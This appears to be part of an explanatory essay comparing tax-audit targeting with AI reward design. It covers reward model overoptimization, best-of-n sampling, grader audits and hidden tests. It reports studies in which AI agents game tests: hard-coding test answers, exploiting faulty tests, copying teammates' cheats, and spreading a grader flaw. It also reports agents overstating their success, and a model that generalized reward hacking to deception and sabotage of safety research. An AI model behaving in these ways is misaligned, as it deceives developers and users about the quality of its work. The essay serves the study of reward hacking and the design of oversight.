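Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1% of answers have an average score of 2.67 × 1.41 = 3.77. Half of the variance in scores comes from noise, so the average true value of these answers is half their average score, or 1.88.

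| Answers selected | Average score | Average true value | True value if the score had no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

A tax agency that relied on such scores without adjusting them would expect its audits to find twice as much as they did. The Italian forests did not produce this error because their predictions were accurate on average.

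Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for noise of this kind when both averages are zero:

expected true value = score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

Under this rule, stricter selection is disappointing but never harmful, because true value keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues got a worse result in experiments that used a large reward model in place of human judges. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. When they optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the large one scored the language model's answers higher at first and then lower, which they call overoptimization.

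One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. The true gain followed

gain = d × (α − βd)

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is gone.

Choosing the best of more answers can lower true quality if the reward model ranks a rare kind of bad answer highest. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model gives answer A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. The answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model ranks C first, then A, then B. A single answer has an average quality of 0.74. Choosing the reward model's top-ranked answer out of four raises this to 0.84, because that answer is usually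 A. Choosing from 100 lowers it to 0.47, because C appears in 87% of sets that size and is chosen whenever it appears. Checking the reward model on a few ordinary answers would probably not reveal the problem, since it ranks A and B correctly.

Later researchers have mostly studied how far developers can safely optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. They conclude that developers should let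 a model's distance from its starting point grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. In both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues, another reward model supplied the "true" values, so the exact curves may differ for human judgments.

Collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model also helps, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks with each round.

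### Rewards for completing a task

A coding task usually counts as complete when the program passes the supplied tests. This is a narrow target, like the IRS's search for overclaimed credits, which found little of the other tax the same people owed.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what such a target misses. The researchers gave coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the hidden tests, which used several features together, as a real user would. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or grouping alone, and a hidden test would use both in one query. The written specification already required everything in the hidden tests.

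Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but pass rates on the hidden tests were lower. With Claude Code, one of the agents tested, they were 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks that needed more than 25,000. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

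Zhao and colleagues seem to go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. One agent was clearly gaming the visible tests when it wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored their answers. But other programs had features that worked separately and failed together, which can also happen to an honest programmer who runs out of time. The user gets a broken program in both cases, but the remedies may differ.

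### Gaming the check

Ecuadorian firms raised their reported revenue to match the tax agency's figure, then offset most of the increase by reporting higher costs. A language model trained on legal questions improved its score in a similar way. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested the model on 320 questions not used in training. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four of its earlier errors. Its answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

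Researchers can also build tasks that make gaming easy to identify. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) contains programming problems with a faulty test, so a correct program fails and only one that exploits the test can pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used these problems in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible.

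When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read each other's submissions, and code that had passed the visible tests was labeled "accepted". In the first round, before there were any submissions to read, 33% cheated. Most of this increase came from one sentence in the instructions, in which agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's cheating submission labeled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

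Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. A note saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents may have treated the record of a cheat as both permission and instructions, and a rejection withdraws only the permission.

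Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, and 14 of the 17 used the same model. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model tested, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The 94% is therefore not a general rate for AI agents. But similar behavior has spread without anyone planting it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The others learned of it through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used the flaw to get the remaining 34 marked as solved.

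It is unclear whether stronger models game their tests more. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, while *ImpossibleBench* generally found more cheating in them. These results may be compatible, because a stronger model is more likely to finish an honest program when one is possible and more able to find an exploit when it isn't. The UK's AI Security Institute found no clear trend in its tests of hacking skills. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analyzed tried to cheat at least some of the time.

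How evaluators count cheating attempts can determine the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

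### Flagged conversations and random samples

A developer studying how a model behaves in use might read the conversations that users complain about or that an automatic filter flags. This creates the selective labels problem. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of a million conversations. 400 of the flagged ones contain a serious mistake, and 2,000 of the other 999,000 do too. A developer who reads only the flagged ones will learn that 40% of the flags are correct, but not that the filter misses five sixths of the conversations with serious mistakes. If the developer trains a new filter on those 1,000 conversations, the new filter may mainly learn to find what the old one already finds, as seems to have happened with India's search for bogus firms.

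A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 24 serious mistakes, which implies about 2,400 in total. With so few cases, the estimate could easily be off by 40%, but it would cover every kind of conversation, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. But a mistake that occurs once in a million conversations would almost certainly not appear in a sample of this size, so developers also need flags. They can read all the flagged conversations and a random share of the rest, then weight the results as Henderson and colleagues did with audits.

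Vaid used a similar method to check for cheating. A program flagged suspicious code, and AI readers then examined every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others. In the first experiment, 22% of the flags were false alarms, so Vaid revised the program. Reading only the flagged code would have revealed the false alarms but not any cheating the program had missed.

The research organization Transluce came closer to sampling ordinary use in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. It applied an AI judge to all 8,600 real coding sessions in its data, whether or not anyone had complained. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case of the agent overstating its success, for example by reporting tests it had never run. This estimate is limited because the sessions were not a random sample of all coding work. In addition, a skeptical second model reviewed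 only the sessions already judged severe, so it could remove false alarms but not add missed cases.

Selection can also feed a model's habits back into training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces several models' mentions of goblins and other creatures to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of all other responses. OpenAI then trained later models partly on answers written by earlier ones, and the habit spread beyond the personality. OpenAI first measured the habit because a safety researcher happened to notice a few mentions of goblins and asked colleagues to include the word in a check for verbal tics. A harmful habit that involved less unusual words might have taken longer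 to find.

### Designing a better reward

The tax cases suggest choosing the target first, because more accurate predictions cannot correct a badly chosen target. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, a model with the broader target detected more underreported tax than selecting audits with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits would have. A developer of coding agents could similarly reward programs for passing tests that combine features. Such tests, like the broader audits, cost more per case, so a developer with a fixed budget may have to use fewer tasks to grade each one properly.

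Once the developer has chosen a target, it should check a random sample of the answers that the grader accepts. The IRS does something similar when it fits DIF to random audits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer can't replace such checks with a closer study of the training data. A grader that accepts only correct answers and one that also accepts wrong answers produce identical training records if they accept the same answers, so no analysis of those records can tell the two graders apart.

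They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a grader that checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share only to 97.2%. The task was artificial and the audits never made mistakes, so developers should not expect such good results from human reviewers.

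Developers should also keep some tests out of the reward, since a model can target a visible test just as Ecuadorian firms targeted the agency's revenue figure. Vaid recommends labeling an agent's work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Hidden tests gradually lose their value if developers keep using the results to choose models, so developers should replace them periodically.

Pass marks also need care, because a model rewarded only for reaching one has no reason to do better. Spanish firms responded to a threshold in a similar way, staying just below the revenue level that brought closer monitoring. Partial credit would avoid the sudden jump in reward at the pass mark, though a model can game that too.

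Michigan's unemployment agency counted an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, so its results seemed to improve when letters failed to arrive. A grader can likewise award points for something other than good work. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, advises making tasks "guess-proof," since a model can otherwise be rewarded for a lucky guess. If a grader cannot determine whether an answer is right, the developer should record the case separately instead of counting it as a success or a failure.

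The Dutch tax authority stopped using nationality in its risk model after it no longer helped predict errors, although using it had been unlawful all along. A reward model may similarly learn that people prefer long or confident answers. Even if length and confidence predict approval, developers should decide before training whether the model should reward them.

Finally, a better score matters only if it leads to a change outside the test. India's model identified nonexistent firms accurately, but the inspections did not measurably increase cancellations, and inspectors in Senegal often never opened the cases an algorithm chose. A developer can check by giving the new model to a random group of users and comparing their finished work with that of people who still have the old one. The developer should also ask the users, as researchers in Punjab had to ask property owners about bribes.

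### Where the comparison breaks down

Ranking tax returns resembles best-of-n sampling, because both choose among things that already exist. Reinforcement learning changes the model that produces the answers. Taxpayers respond to an agency's proxy only if they notice it and think responding is worth the trouble, and most of the Ecuadorian firms that received a notice did nothing. Training pushes a model toward the proxy at every step, so gaming is likely to go much further in AI training than the tax studies suggest, as it did in the digit-replacement experiment.

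Training can also affect a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes an Anthropic study in which a model that learned to exploit its tests became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The tax studies contain no evidence that firms become more dishonest in general when they inflate their administrative costs.

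However, direct training also makes audits more powerful. A tax agency may have to audit a large share of returns to deter evasion, because each person weighs the risk separately. With a model, a correction based on a few answers can change all the others, which is why auditing a quarter of them was almost as good as auditing them all. A tax agency also can't replace its taxpayers, whereas a developer can change the reward and train the model again.

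Tests on a model are easy to repeat, whereas the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. Vaid could give the same model the same problem many times and change only the label on a teammate's code, so differences in cheating very probably came from the label. But the results are reliable only for the situation tested, and a developer who had tested Vaid's main model only on its own would have badly misjudged how it behaves in a team.

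The true value is harder to define for AI than for tax. Tax law sets an amount owed, even if nobody can measure it exactly, but no comparable standard defines the best answer to a request for advice, and people who rate answers may sincerely disagree. Programming and mathematics are closer to the tax case, which may be one reason so many studies of reward hacking use them.

Taxpayers also have rights, and audits take their time and money even if they did nothing wrong. Testing a model mainly uses computing power and the developer's own staff, so developers can justify far more random checks than a tax agency could. The advantage shrinks when the checks use real conversations, which may contain medical or financial details that users never expected a stranger to read. An agency that audits Black taxpayers at several times the rate of others also has to justify that difference to the people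 it audits. Fairness does not require a developer to audit a model's poems as often as its programs.
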